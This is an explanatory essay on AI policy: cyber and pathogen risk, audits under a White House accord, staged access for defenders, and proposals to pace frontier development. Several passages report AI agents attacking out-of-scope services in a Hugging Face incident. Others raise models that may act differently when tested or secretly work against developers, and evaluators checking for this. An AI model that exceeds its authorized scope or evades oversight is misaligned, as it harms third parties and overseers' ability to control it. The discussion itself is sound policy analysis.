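The same skills help attackers. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 percent. In an exercise with the industrial security firm Dragos, GPT-6 Cyber identified the operating equipment of a simulated power plant and found two previously unknown flaws in the software that manages its protective relays. Rob T. Lee, who leads AI work at Dragos, warned that scouting a target before an attack now takes less skill.

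GPT-6 Cyber also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, which scored 42.4 percent. This somewhat supports Sandberg's preference for specific protective tools over general progress, although the two models are from the same generation and general progress may explain much of what both can do. For undiscovered flaws, faster AI progress looks best if attackers would soon have found the same flaws anyway and maintainers have time to repair them. If either condition isn't met, faster progress may add more danger than it removes.

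The comparison is harder to judge for new pathogens. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days, so faster design would matter mainly for viruses without well-studied relatives. More capable models might also help someone create such a virus. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a biological attacker also needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can make those harder to get without restricting AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences.

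Screening may miss a sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Respirators and cleaner air would still work against an unfamiliar airborne pathogen, and they don't help an attacker. They provide a lot of defense for the risk they add, but they cannot replace a vaccine. Whether faster AI has the larger net benefit depends on how likely an engineered attack is, which nobody has measured.

### What can governments adopt against misaligned AI?

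Most measures against misaligned AI are duties on the companies that develop it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to enter other systems in unintended ways.
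- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, citing the accord as one reason. One evaluator, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Another, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. These checks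 may find problems before a release, but they have not yet produced results.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such checks will constrain a company that wants to evade them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that developers could game the required risk reports, and that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. State laws can at least make duties binding, and Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits and security duties for developers.

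The US government has little capacity of its own to check the work. Its center for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Lawsuits are another check. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

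Newer models may also behave better. ENTER.CO reported that in an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking out-of-scope services in 99.93 percent of trials without safety instructions, compared with 94.49 percent for the previous version. If 1,200 agents acted independently at these rates, about one would attack with GPT-6 Cyber, compared with about 66 with the previous version.

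This evidence only weakly supports faster AI progress. The model's training included a simulation of the same incident, according to CyberScoop, so the test may partly measure how well the model learned to handle that one incident. OpenAI also worries that the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If the simulation did produce the improvement, it did so as targeted safety training, which a company could also give to a model that is no more capable than its predecessor.

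### How long do defenders have?

Audits mostly concern what a model does under its developer's control. To prevent misuse by outsiders, society needs to prepare before they get similar models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She bases the idea on two cost trends. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government may be able to track the few companies at the frontier for years, but it cannot keep the ability to hack a power grid scarce forever.

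The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability:

Time to prepare = adaptation buffer + warning before the capability appears

Suppose a capability first appears in a restricted model in January and in freely available models in July, which gives a buffer of six months. If tests had given clear warning the previous April, defenders would have 15 months. Toner therefore recommends both better forecasting and limited restrictions that delay wide access. She suggests that governments use the extra time to train infrastructure operators, plan for recovery from major cyberattacks, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

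Faster AI can lengthen or shorten the buffer, depending on who speeds up. If every developer works twice as fast, the 15 months shrink to seven and a half. If only the leading developer speeds up and reaches the capability in October instead of January, the buffer grows from six months to nine. The second case is a good argument for accelerating a careful leader, but it assumes that followers do not copy the leader's advances. AISI's estimates suggest that followers have kept up, because open-weight models now trail the leading closed models by less than they did in 2025.

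Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument. A buffer protects society while only responsible actors have a dangerous capability, but a misaligned model can do harm before the capability spreads to anyone else, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Restriction or resilience?

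Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restrictions on AI can give defenders only a few extra months. Nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading, has partly worked for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium. AI has no similar physical bottleneck. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these restrictions fail.

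Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get AI-assisted security testing, and bug bounties would cover more than technology companies' products. They cite the history of fuzzers and similar tools, which have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download the tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the development.

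This precedent has limits. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to turn it into an attack, which gives the software's maker time to respond. New models can do both, so defenders have less time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition, and they recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This weakens their own case, since a government that cannot coordinate well may also fail to deliver resilience. The poor response to emailed security warnings shows that even free help is hard to deliver. But poor coordination also affects nonproliferation, because the government must enforce restrictions for as long as the danger lasts.

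The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* reaches a similar conclusion about chip restrictions. It recommends focusing on securing AI where people use it and encouraging developers to release open-source models for defense. Releasing open models carries more risk because attackers can also download them and remove their safeguards.

None of these writers claims that adoption policies rule out any control of AI. Before the June executive order, Kapoor and Narayanan called voluntary pre-release testing a relatively mild intervention that could give defenders time. Toner supports delaying the release of open models by months or years. They disagree with supporters of nonproliferation largely over whether restriction can be a permanent defense.

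### Should defenders get the strongest models first?

Some security researchers worry more about their own lack of access to AI than about its spread. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, The Vanguard USA reported, citing TechCrunch. A defender whose model is a year older than the attacker's may lose.

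A related argument is that the newest models can always defend against older ones, because they find flaws before the older models can exploit them. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but only if people build the newer models into defensive products and services. Both arguments support wider access for defenders more than they support faster training. Approving more hospitals and utilities to use an existing model improves their defense immediately without creating a more capable attacker.

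Staged access combines the two routes. Selected defenders get time to repair their systems using a frontier model, a product of AI progress, before others get the model. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made staged access federal policy. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

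Trump postponed signing the executive order in May, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

The program is voluntary, but the government soon had considerable influence over releases. On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting its new model at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI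 to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). Companies wanted to become trusted partners but were confused about the program (The Information, *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*). Officials who choose partners without clear criteria could favor well-connected companies over those with the most to protect.

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders use it. In the simplified patching example, the share of machines protected before attackers get the model is

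Share protected = 1 − 2^(−head start ÷ installation half-life)

| Head start | Half-life of 100 days | Half-life of 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19% | 65% |
| 60 days | 34% | 88% |
| 180 days | 71% | 99.8% |

A 60-day head start with fast installation protects more machines than a 180-day head start with slow installation. The figures are optimistic because vendors need time to write patches and some machines never receive them. But they show why staged access and adoption policies work better together than alone.

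The first head start lasted only about two months. Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the same class, in June (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Safeguards on the public model may have extended the head start, but only for as long as they stopped attackers.

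The choice of partners matters as much as the length of the delay. GPT-6 Cyber's first customers include Cisco, CrowdStrike and Mozilla, which can protect millions of users by fixing their own products, but a rural hospital benefits only if it installs those fixes. The executive order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion program to subsidize defenders with few resources. If the money pays only for model use, it will help them find flaws but not hire staff to fix them.

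Staged access adds less risk than public release, though someone could still steal or misuse a partner's account. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. ENTER.CO reported that customers must normally connect from approved internet addresses and that OpenAI blocks high-risk activity against infrastructure such as power plants.

### The case for pacing

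In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing the development of frontier AI as well as its release. His reasons are that AI has increasingly helped to build its own successors since the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet with a lasting botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

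Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training, but he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers use the time to improve alignment.

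Amodei argues that a slowdown now would give researchers something useful to study, unlike a pause in 2023, because current models are capable enough to show the relevant failures. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that safety research needs ever stronger models. It also fits the three-step example above, in which a government gains by taking the first two steps and skipping the third. But his estimate of the danger is a forecast, and nobody knows which real advance would do more harm than good.

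According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. This opposition matters because the adaptation buffer would shrink if only the leaders slowed down. Amodei would respond with tighter limits on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft and unauthorized copying of models, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest measure but doubt that they delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for long.

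In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He added a speed limit on self-improving AI, and he wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable even if they comply with the new rules. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for not saying whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

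Pacing would also give adoption policies more time to work. A one-year delay would let a town with old pump controllers include new ones in its next budget. But any defense that does depend on better AI would also arrive later, along with new medicines and other benefits. Pacing is therefore most attractive when governments and companies use the delay to repair known weaknesses, and hard to justify if they don't.

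### Is policy too slow to matter?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If policy is that slow, the dangers that adoption policies are meant to address may have changed by the time the policies take effect.

Recent estimates suggest that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. The table shows how much this length would grow during two adoption policies if the trend held.

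| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order to publication of BOD 26-04 | 8 days | 0.07 | 1.05 times |
| Executive order to binding time limits | 188 days | 1.5 | About 3 times |
| Cyber Resilience Act, entry into force to reporting duty | 21 months | 5.25 | About 38 times |
| Cyber Resilience Act, entry into force to full application | 36 months | 9 | 512 times |

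If a model could complete a one-hour task when the Act entered into force in December 2024, its successor in December 2027 would be able to complete about three months of full-time work. The objection is therefore right that governments cannot wait for a dangerous capability to appear before they start writing such a law.

The patch directive shows that some policies can move much faster. CISA already had the legal power to issue it, and published it eight days after the order, which had allowed 30. But CISA had probably done much of the work beforehand. On 4 June, two days after the order, its acting director announced that a directive would come that week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). Publishing a rule is also easier than carrying it out. IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) warned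 that staff cuts could leave the agency unable to run effective programs.

A 512-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean 512 times as many successful attacks, because attackers still need targets and defenders can use the same models. A slow law can also stay useful as AI improves. For example, automatic updates under the Cyber Resilience Act will protect a router whether a person or an AI model found the flaw.

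Speeding up AI would not solve the timing problem either. If task length doubled every three months instead of four, it would double 12 times in the Act's three years, and society would have to prepare for a 4,096-fold increase. A doubling time of eight months would reduce that to about 23-fold. A remedy designed by a more advanced model would still need trials, approval and installation, and the world would be changing faster in the meantime.

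Rules with fixed numbers need revising most often. A three-day deadline for patching can help when attackers need a week to write an exploit, but it helps less when they need an hour. CISA can replace its directive under existing powers, whereas changing the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act would generally require agreement between the European Parliament and national governments.
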